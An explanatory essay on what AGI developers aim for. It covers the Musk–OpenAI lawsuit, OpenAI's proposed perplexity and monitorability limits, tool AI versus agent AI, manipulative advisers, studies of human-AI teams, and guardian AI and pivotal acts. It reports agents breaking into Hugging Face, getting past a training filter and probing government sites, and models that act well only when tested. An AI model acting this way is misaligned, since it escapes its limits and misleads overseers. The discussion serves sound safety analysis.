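Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, wanted a court to undo the restructuring. He had sued in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others of "stealing a charity". He also wanted Altman removed and, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, sought $150 billion in damages. OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had made a binding promise to stay a pure nonprofit and that advanced AI needed far more money than a charity could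 raise. They accused Musk of trying to sabotage a competitor of his own company, xAI. Musk's earlier proposals for OpenAI didn't help his case. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* recounts that in early 2018 he proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI, or that he become the majority owner of a for-profit arm.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and OpenAI had argued that he knew, or should have known, about the move towards profit well before those periods began. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the case. As IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* explains, the court therefore never had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments,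 and the verdict does not prove either side right about the mission.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. xAI brought an appeal against OpenAI to that court over the summer, in a separate case about data-centre trade secrets.

### How far beyond human level

None of this wording sets an upper limit, because surpassing people means doing better by any amount. A machine slightly better than people at most paid jobs would meet the Charter's definition, and so would one that no person could understand. The mission is to make AGI beneficial, so it continues after AGI arrives, and a more capable machine could always bring more benefit.

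AI could surpass human ability by a very large margin. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that first appeared in June, places human ability on a continuum that ends at a theoretical ideal, which co-author Hutter formalised as AIXI. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the report describes as a system more capable than large organisations of people, lies between the two.

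The comparison with organisations is much more demanding than the one in the Charter. No single engineer can design an airliner, but a firm with thousands of engineers can. A machine that beat each of those engineers at their own job would have surpassed human performance in the Charter's sense, but it might still be unable to design an airliner. Thousands of copies working together might be able to. The DeepMind group describes such collectives as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with more computing power, new kinds of AI, and AI systems that improve AI systems.

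Genewein and colleagues argue from three trends that progress might be quick. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Together, these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. If that rate held for a decade, effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold.

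They also calculate what would happen if spending stopped growing and models stopped becoming more capable. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given piece of AI work by about three-quarters each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost around $250,000 after six years and a little under $1,000 after ten. Models no more capable than today's could therefore become serious rivals to people at paid work on price alone, and tests of skill would not detect that they had surpassed people in this way.

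The group qualifies these extrapolations. If each further gain in ability needs ten times more computing power than the last, ten-billion-fold growth would produce only ten gains. Progress might also run into limits by the end of the decade. The group adds that even superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might, for example, fail to cure ageing. But nothing in the report suggests that progress would stop at human level unless builders chose to stop there.

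### OpenAI's principles of 2026

At the start of 2026, OpenAI had no stated limit of this kind. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, sets out five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The mission sentence is unchanged, but the emphasis moves from building AGI to spreading it. OpenAI aims to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible so that a few companies don't control superintelligence.

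Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the new document has no pledge to assist a rival. Instead, OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI left the old Charter on its website, so it never formally withdrew the pledge, but a rival would be unwise to count on it.

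In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) went further in *Built for broad benefit*, writing that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". They argued that it would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. The same plan lists an automated AI researcher among the company's goals, along with faster economic growth and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. They also called for an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary.

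This is hard to reconcile with the Charter's definition. If a machine outperforms people at most paid work and needs little supervision, employers will want to use it instead of people. OpenAI could reply that a machine's ability to do a job doesn't oblige anyone to give it the job. A hospital could still choose human nurses, but a small accounting firm whose competitors have all automated would have less freedom to keep human staff. The choice that Altman and Pachocki want to preserve would then depend on laws or customs that OpenAI doesn't control.

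### The September pause

A company's priorities are easier to judge when it gives something up for them. In September 2026, two months after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay OpenAI published on 30 November, describes the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost".

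News agencies reported different causes for the pause. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an agent that had bypassed an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites.

The pause is evidence against the simplest version of Ebrahim's criticism, that OpenAI always puts profit first. A company that did so would have been reluctant to stop, and OpenAI stopped without waiting for the international coordination it had asked for in June. But the estimate of the competitive disadvantage comes from OpenAI itself, and a company whose agents keep going where they shouldn't also has commercial reasons to stop them. Because the pause was a response to misbehaviour, it also doesn't show whether OpenAI would stop because a well-behaved model had become too capable.

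### A limit relative to people

In its November essay, OpenAI proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned machine if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. OpenAI also wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

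OpenAI had previously suggested other kinds of limits. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of an agreed cap on how fast frontier capability grows each year. Under such a cap, capability could still grow indefinitely over time. In November 2025, the company wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. This condition applies only to use, so a laboratory could meet it while building systems of any capability. A limit on the gap between machines and people is the closest OpenAI has come to specifying how far machines should surpass human performance.

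The proposed test for passing the first threshold is monitorability, meaning whether people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers can now read much of the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and they use automatic monitors to search it for signs of trouble. OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Putting this test first makes sense because a model that knows when it is being tested may behave well only then, and other safety tests would mean little if nobody could detect this.

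### Perplexity as the yardstick

Developers need a metric to set a limit. OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, and calls it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for perplexity eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that in a passage of three tokens it gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. The log-perplexity is the average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, without the minus sign:

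(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3 ≈ 0.92

The perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0, but no model can reach this because text is never fully predictable.

Pachocki published log-perplexities for OpenAI's models on the company's own computer code. The middle columns below show them converted in the same way, assuming natural logarithms. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

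| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown, but OpenAI expects "transformative capabilities" |

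Pachocki argues that these seemingly tiny differences in perplexity matter, because new abilities have kept appearing as perplexity fell, including ones that no benchmark was designed to look for. A limit on perplexity could therefore hold back a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for. He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain value until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning.

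The main objection is that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. It measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki himself lists among its weaknesses that reasoning step by step greatly improves a model's answers but leaves its perplexity unchanged. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Once a limit began to restrict pretraining, developers would also have a strong incentive to focus on those later stages.

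Comparing models from different laboratories is also difficult, because they may split text into different tokens. Suppose one model treats the word "return" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another splits it into "re" and "turn" and gives each part 1/2. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the log-perplexity per token is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. That gap is larger than the whole range in OpenAI's table. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested scoring models per byte of text instead, which would remove this distortion. Microsoft could publish a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model only because the model uses OpenAI's tokens and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test data.

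Other critics doubt the figures or what they show. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Ajeya Cotra of METR, however, called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around. A colleague of hers thought it better than measuring computing power alone, since more efficient algorithms let a laboratory get a better model from the same computers. These are good reasons to publish the number but less convincing reasons to make it the main limit. Pachocki has not yet proposed a value or a date for the first limit.

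Perplexity has another weakness for OpenAI's purpose because it provides no human baseline. Researchers could ask volunteers to guess the next token of OpenAI's code, but the result would tell them little about how well a judge or a nurse understands what a machine is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* quotes Altman as saying that society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. Society must first specify which people it is comparing AI with. OpenAI would let the limit rise as human capabilities grow, and a good AI assistant makes people more capable. If the comparison is with people who have AI assistants, each better model raises the limit for the next.

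## Helping people decide

Some researchers would rather have machines that improve human decisions than machines that outperform human decision-makers. This purpose is older than the term AGI, and its first versions required far less than AGI.

### What Licklider and Engelbart left to people

In the spring and summer of 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. For example, he spent several hours making the results of six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise comparable, because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but many researchers would recognise the pattern.

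*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed giving clerical work to a machine. The person would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and judge results. The machine would find information, turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data and plot graphs. It could also evaluate possible actions when there was enough data for formal analysis. People would handle very improbable situations, because there are so many of these that one or another comes up fairly often.

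The machine had to respond while the person was still thinking. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week, after the battle is over, receives a 20-foot sheet of paper full of numbers.

Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last. He conceded that machines would probably one day outdo the brain in most of its functions. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines could do significant military thinking alone by 1980, which left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. He added that the 15 years could turn out to be 10 or 500. Even his rule that people set the goals applied "at least in the early years". His case for having people decide depended on their being useful, so anyone who wants people to keep deciding after machines become better at it needs another reason.

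In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart defined his aim as increasing people's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He listed four means by which a culture extends people's abilities: artifacts (including computers), language, methods and training. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with all four, so a better computer might achieve little if its user had not learned new ways of working.

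Engelbart describes an architect who works with a computer "clerk". The architect thinks up several layouts for a house on a steep hillside and tries them on a screen. The clerk draws each layout from any angle, looks up catalogue data and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Ordinary design software can now do much of the clerk's work without general intelligence. An adviser that could help with any decision would need to be closer to AGI, because a question about moving house can involve law, medicine and the family's finances.

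### Tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, applied the idea to AGI. He was co-director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why it would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on friendly AI. He thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only displays the calculation, with the likely consequences and the alternatives.

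Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and get another. Tricking the driver would serve no purpose, because the program doesn't have the goal of bringing about any particular journey. Karnofsky thought AGI could work the same way and would be extraordinarily useful as well as much safer. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a similar system, Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

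Google Maps makes the idea look easier than it is, because a driver can take in a route at a glance. A plan to reform a health service might run to thousands of steps, and a summary has to leave most of them out. Armstrong points out that, even without any intention to deceive, the summary might omit the one drawback people would care about.

Karnofsky also considered the objection that a tool must act to collect data. He answered that it could work with the data it has and recommend what to collect next. Once experience showed that people didn't need to review such recommendations in some area, they could let the system skip the review. This is sensible, but each such exception makes the tool more of an agent.

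### Why tools face pressure to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs for an economic reason and a technical one.

The economic reason to remove people from decisions is that they are slow. Suppose a bank's AI takes 50 minutes to prepare a loan decision and an officer takes 10 minutes to check it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the total falls from 60 minutes to 10.5, and the officer's check takes up about 95% of that. Speeding up the AI further can save at most 30 seconds, so the bank can get much faster only by removing the officer. Companies that trade shares in microseconds can't have a person check each trade.

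The technical reason is that acting helps a system learn. A doctor who can order the next test usually reaches a diagnosis with fewer tests than one who must work from a fixed file. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to just answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act. This argument is correct about performance but leaves out safety. Letting a system act is worthwhile only if the harm from bad actions is smaller than the gain.

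Tools can also change the world without acting themselves. Drivers follow the routes that Google Maps displays, and if enough of them take the same shortcut, they create a traffic jam.

Since then, the market has mostly gone the way Branwen predicted. Companies that first sold chatbots now sell agents that write and run code or operate a web browser. But Branwen also claims that people want results and regard advice as a poor substitute, which is true of a drive to the airport but less true of a vote or a marriage. People want to make those choices themselves, and a machine that chose for them without consulting them would take that away, even if it chose very well.

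### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a way to have general ability without a general agent. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as delivering bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's model is translation, where a superb translator might need to know chemistry, history and psychology, but uses that knowledge only to translate the text, and the job ends when the text is finished. Comprehensive AI services would cover every task this way. The range would keep growing because developing new services is itself a service, which AI can increasingly perform.

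Drexler describes how such a system might design a machine or a building:

1. A conversational service works out with the client what the client wants.
2. Another service turns the description into technical specifications, and the client can revise them.
3. A third group generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications.
4. The client chooses among the designs that pass.

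Engelbart's architect thought up the layouts and left the checking to the clerk, while Drexler's client leaves both tasks to the machine. People still decide, but they choose from options they couldn't have produced and may not fully understand.

Drexler partly answers the problem of speed. He accepts that machines will take over tactical decisions such as guiding a missile, where a second's delay can be fatal. Strategic decisions usually allow more time. American planners, for example, have spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that provides for an almost immediate response. Drexler also points out that a system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options, so a leader gains little by giving up the final choice. This seems right for a head of government with a week to decide, but it is less reassuring for the loan officer, whose employer can compare her cost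 with the software's.

Companies train one large model and use it for translation, programming and legal questions, which is not quite what Drexler's picture suggests. They can still confine the model to a single task through its instructions and permissions, and Drexler always held that broad knowledge was compatible with a narrow task. But that limit depends on how the company has set up the model, so someone who changes the permissions can turn a translator into an agent in an afternoon.

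### Advice that aims to persuade

An adviser can lack the power to act and still get its way by manipulating its client. Drexler traces this danger to what developers reward. Suppose that, by the adviser's reckoning, an operation is worth 10 points to a patient and going without it is worth 4. If the adviser describes the risks honestly, half the patients agree to the operation. If it plays them down, 90% agree. The average results are:

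- with honest advice, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 points
- with misleading advice, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points

Developers who reward the adviser for results across all patients therefore reward it for misleading them. The patients may be healthier on average, but they are no longer making the decision. Drexler proposes rewarding the adviser for how good the result would be if the patient followed the advice. That figure is 10 in both cases, so the adviser gains nothing by misleading people.

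This solution is hard to apply because developers see the results of surgery only for patients who had it. If they use those results as the reward, an adviser can raise its average reward by frightening the sickest patients, who would have done worst, out of surgery. Developers need an estimate of how every patient would have fared with surgery, including those who refused it.

Drexler also warns that competition may favour advice that people like over advice that is good for them. A company that trains its adviser as he recommends could lose customers to one whose adviser flatters them.

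### Meta's and Microsoft's promises

Meta adopted the language of empowerment in July 2025 with a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence* (2025). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that this decade would probably settle whether superintelligence became a tool for personal empowerment or a force for replacing large parts of society. The trade publication PPC Land quotes his aim of giving people this power "to direct it towards what they value in their own lives". *Meta Pivots on AI Under the Cover of a Superb Quarter* (Lee, 2025) quotes him contrasting this aim with that of rivals who would automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output".

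The letter commits Meta to building superintelligence and distributing it widely. It sets no limit on capability, and its promise of empowerment doesn't require the AI to ask users before each action, since a personal agent that books flights and answers messages without asking could also count as empowering.

Zuckerberg also qualified Meta's practice of publishing its models for anyone to use. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale the practice back. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that anyone can download, and in September Zuckerberg said that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Both decisions are consistent with the letter.

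Meta's advertising business is a greater threat to the promise. In December 2025 the company began, in most countries, to use people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose which ads they see. An assistant can serve what its user values and also help advertisers sell shoes, but Meta earns money from the advertising, which is the incentive Drexler warned about.

Microsoft announced its "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025, soon after a new agreement with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI independently. Suleyman wrote that such systems would always serve people. He preferred AI built for particular domains and kept within limits to an unbounded, highly autonomous system. His examples were a companion for everyone, expert medical diagnosis and plentiful clean energy. A month later he said that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape its control.

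Microsoft's statement is therefore more specific than Meta's about autonomy, and an outsider could in principle tell if the company broke it. But Microsoft decides what counts as a high degree of autonomy and when a system might get out of control. It has also built general language models such as MAI-2, which don't fit easily with its preference for particular domains, although a company can use a general model in a narrow product.

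In February 2026 Suleyman predicted that AI would fully automate most tasks in office work within 12 to 18 months. He could believe this and still want people to remain in charge, but a company that sells the automation can hardly treat it as outside its control. Neither company has clearly broken its word, partly because neither made many specific promises.

### Why accuracy is not enough

To use advice well, a person has to know how much to trust it each time. An adviser is calibrated if events it gives a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time.

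Suppose an orchard owner must decide each evening whether to protect her blossom from frost. Protection costs $1,000, and frost on unprotected trees costs $5,000, so she should pay whenever the chance of frost is above 20%. Over 100 nights, a calibrated adviser gives these forecasts:

| Adviser's forecast | Nights | Nights with frost | Best decision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of frost | 60 | 3 | Don't protect | $15,000 |
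| 40% chance of frost | 40 | 16 | Protect | $40,000 |

Her total cost is $55,000. If she had to turn each forecast into a yes or no, she would write "no frost" every time, since the probability of frost is never above half. That would be right on 81 nights out of 100.

An overconfident adviser with the same instruments also says "no frost" every night, but claims to be 99% sure. It too is right on 81 nights. The owner believes it, never protects her trees, and loses $95,000 to the 19 frosts. She would have lost the same amount with no adviser, because past records show frost on 19% of nights, just under her threshold for paying to protect the trees. The overconfident adviser therefore saves her nothing, while the other adviser saves her $40,000 with the same accuracy.

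Calibration isn't enough either. An adviser that announced a 19% chance of frost every night would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The owner needs forecasts that separate the dangerous nights from the safe ones without exaggerating how well they do it.

### What happened when people and AI decided together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT published the best-known summary of experiments on people working with AI systems. They combined 106 experiments, with 370 measured effects, from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

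On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone, by 0.23. The losses were in tasks where people made decisions. In tasks where they created something, such as text or images, the teams did better on average, but there were too few studies to rule out chance.

Combining people with AI brought a gain of 0.46 where people alone were better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 where the AI alone was better. In one experiment on recognising fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. This is probably because people who know birds can tell when the AI has made a mistake, while people who can hardly recognise a fake review can't, so they overrule the AI at the wrong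 times.

This is evidence against the idea that a person with a superhuman adviser will decide better than the adviser would alone. But the experiments are old, and few of them involved chatbots that could explain an answer or respond to a follow-up question.

The problem persisted in later work with chatbots. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some users left out important symptoms, and some didn't pick the right suggestion from several. These models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. But the failure was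 in the conversation, and a model that scores higher on medical exams isn't necessarily better at that. By Engelbart's reasoning, the result may also depend on how much training the users had received.

There is a longer record in "advanced chess", in which a person plays with a computer's help. Branwen describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters won by choosing well among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, even a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people's main remaining role was to prepare openings beforehand. Human judgement is unusually easy to do without in chess because the game has one agreed goal and a clear winner, but the sequence resembles the one Licklider expected.

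### Persuasion

If an adviser is very persuasive, its clients can't treat their own conviction as a sign that the advice is right. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026 by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, so the effect wasn't limited to survey answers.

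Good arguments ought to persuade, so a persuasive model isn't necessarily misleading. But in an earlier experiment by Hackenburg's group, with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive about political questions, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. A developer who selects for persuasion may therefore get a model that gives worse advice and convinces more people to follow it.

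### When advice amounts to instruction

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who wants governments to prevent the building of AGI, doubts that people could control a system far more capable than they are, because they could neither understand nor predict it. He expects that people will hand power to such a system if it doesn't take it. They could do so by relying on its advice. If the system is nearly always right and the people it advises can't follow its reasons, its advice is effectively an instruction.

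Suppose an AI adviser chooses between two options and is wrong once in 100 decisions, and that all mistakes are equally bad. A client gains by overruling it only when it is more likely to be wrong than right, so she needs evidence that raises the probability of an error from 1% to over 50%. A client who knows far less than the adviser will rarely have evidence that strong, so she should nearly always follow its advice. If she is a hospital manager or a general, she will also have to explain every refusal that turns out badly, while nobody will blame her for following the machine.

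The argument is convincing about means but weaker about ends. An adviser may know far better than the orchard owner whether frost is coming, but it doesn't necessarily know better whether she should keep the orchard or retire, because that depends on what she wants from the rest of her life. Aguirre could reply that people work out what they want partly by talking to others, and that a persuasive adviser who is always available would influence that too. So the distinction protects her only as long as she forms some of her wishes without the adviser.

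Competing advisers could help, since one can expose what another has left out. Drexler argues that collusion between them would need unusual conditions and that developers could easily disrupt it. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested competition using questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. Two language models argued for different answers and could quote the text. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. That is encouraging, but the judges could rely on the quotations because software checked them against the story. Advisers on economic policy have no such text to quote. If they come from the same model, they may also share a mistake, and then none of them will point it out.

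Reasons that people can check are a better safeguard when available, as with formal proofs in mathematics. Engelbart's architect could also check by going outside on a midsummer morning and looking at the window. But a chess program may choose a move based on millions of positions that no summary can convey. If the real reason is that long, a short explanation may be easy to check but have little to do with why the program chose the move.

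The right to refuse an AI's advice depends more on law and custom than on engineering. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority because they will want to. But most people who work with AI are not senior, and a junior doctor may have the right to overrule the software but find it too risky to do so. Refusal also requires an alternative. If a hospital has dismissed the staff who planned its operating schedule, it can reject the machine's plan but will have no other plan to use.

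## Defending against unfriendly AI

Some people want AGI less as an adviser than as a guard, because they expect somebody else to build a dangerous one. Their argument has four steps:

1. Sooner or later, somebody will build an AI that could cause a catastrophe.
2. People can't stop such an AI, or prevent everyone from building one, unless an equally capable AI helps them.
3. Careful developers can make a capable AI that is safe, and can finish it in time.
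4. They should therefore build it before the dangerous AI arrives, or at least alongside it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, explain why somebody would build a dangerous AI without meaning to. Employers save money by automating work, and the jobs that narrow programs can't do require adaptability, so the reward for building a general system keeps growing. Such a system would have reasons to gather resources and protect itself, because both help with almost any goal. It could threaten people without hating them, just by being indifferent to whether they survive.

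*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) adds a deadline. Computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so the ability to build AGI will spread to weaker and weaker groups. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the first group gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. An agreement among the leading developers would only delay the danger, unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. Aguirre, who wants governments to prevent AGI, rejects this first step in the argument. Most of the other critics accept that the danger is real but disagree about who should provide the defence or what kind of machine it requires.

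### Friendly AI and the Sysop

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, set out the first detailed design for a guardian. He judged friendliness by what an AI does, and required the AI to stay friendly however intelligent it became. Designers therefore can't rely on the AI being too stupid to escape or believing something false. They should also assume they can't restrain it by force, so the AI itself has to want to remain friendly.

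Yudkowsky thought such an AI would probably become a "Sysop", a single operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do almost anything with the matter they owned, but someone who tried to turn his into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an error message. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy. He used it to argue that an all-powerful guardian need not meddle in people's lives.

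He preferred one guardian to a patchwork of communities, each with its own AI, whether military technology favoured attack or defence. If attack is easier, people will keep creating new AIs, most of them good, until one turns out to be an aggressor and overruns everyone outside the existing defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If defence is easier, a cruel ruler can torture trillions of victims behind walls that nobody can break. He concluded that only a guardian underlying every community could prevent these outcomes.

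The argument considers only the two extremes and leaves out the world between them, in which most communities can survive an attack but none can hold out against all the others together. That world is closer to how states have usually lived. The argument also treats the guardian as though it didn't carry the same risks as any other AI. Yudkowsky answered that people abuse power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that a designed mind need not share the tendency. This addresses corruption, but a guardian without any ambition could still misunderstand what is good for people.

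He left the AI to decide whether to take the job. If nobody can be trusted with so much power, he reasoned, a friendly AI would see this and decline. But people would then depend on the AI's judgement about whether to depend on it. The Sysop would answer to no one, and its job would never end, because someone could always try to build another aggressor.

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected friendliness to take less than a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI, so a project that included it would hardly fall behind one that didn't. By 2022 Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a friendly guardian, had come to doubt that anyone could build one in time. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that he would accept a useful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that developers are not on course to achieve even this.

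### One decisive act

A less ambitious idea is to have an AI do one job that removes or greatly reduces the danger, and then stop. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict. Curing cancer doesn't qualify, because the next laboratory could still build an AI that kills everyone. An action that raised the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90% would qualify, but one that raised it from 50% to 51% would not.

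One of Arbital's examples is an AI that can scan human brains and run the copies on computers, but can do little else. Its operators copy 50 researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal. In one week, each copy would have about 190 years to work on alignment. The researchers would no longer be racing anyone, though they might still fail.

Yudkowsky argues that such an AI would not be much safer than a Sysop, even though it has one task and a clear stopping point, because no act is both big enough to prevent rival AGIs and easy enough for a weak AI. If such an act were that easy, people could do it already. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it to show roughly how powerful the AI must be. An AI that could find and destroy every GPU on Earth could also kill everyone, so its makers would have to solve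 alignment first.

This argument is persuasive for acts that require force. It is weaker for work that people know how to do but can't afford, such as checking every line of the software that runs power stations. A cheap AI that runs continuously could do that without exceptional intelligence. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that securing power stations gives an AGI fewer things to attack but doesn't prevent anyone from building one.

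### Critch's objection and the replies

The researcher Andrew Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one project probably will if the world lets them all continue. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022), he rejects the conclusion that the first company with a safe AGI should use it to shut down the others. In his view, a company close to AGI can show startling abilities to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then regulate the industry, so the company needn't do everything itself.

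Critch also thinks merely planning such an act does harm. A company that intends to sabotage its rivals has to hire people willing to take part. They will distrust outsiders, and as the company grows they will start to distrust each other. When some of them leave, competitors learn of the plan, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and hurry to get there first. Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to have that power.

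*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) suggests that many institutions could each bring about part of the same result. Its example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can disable equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One state might design the devices while others install them in their own territory. The change would be gradual, and no single laboratory would alarm the others.

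Yudkowsky challenged the plan in a reply to the post, asking who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and who would control the weapons. He suspected that the plan sounded gentler than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He has a point, since spreading the work among 20 governments doesn't make it voluntary for any other government. But each of the 20 could object before anything happened, which they couldn't do if one company ran the project in secret.

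A commenter on Critch's post complained instead that Critch was making a possibly necessary option shameful to discuss. If humanity does need a pivotal act, the commenter argued, it would be better to have thought about it for decades than to improvise one in the last week. The commenter also pointed out that "safer" has two meanings. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they made it less likely that a bad test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did far more damage. Likewise, a company that refuses to act may avoid causing a disaster but fail to prevent one.

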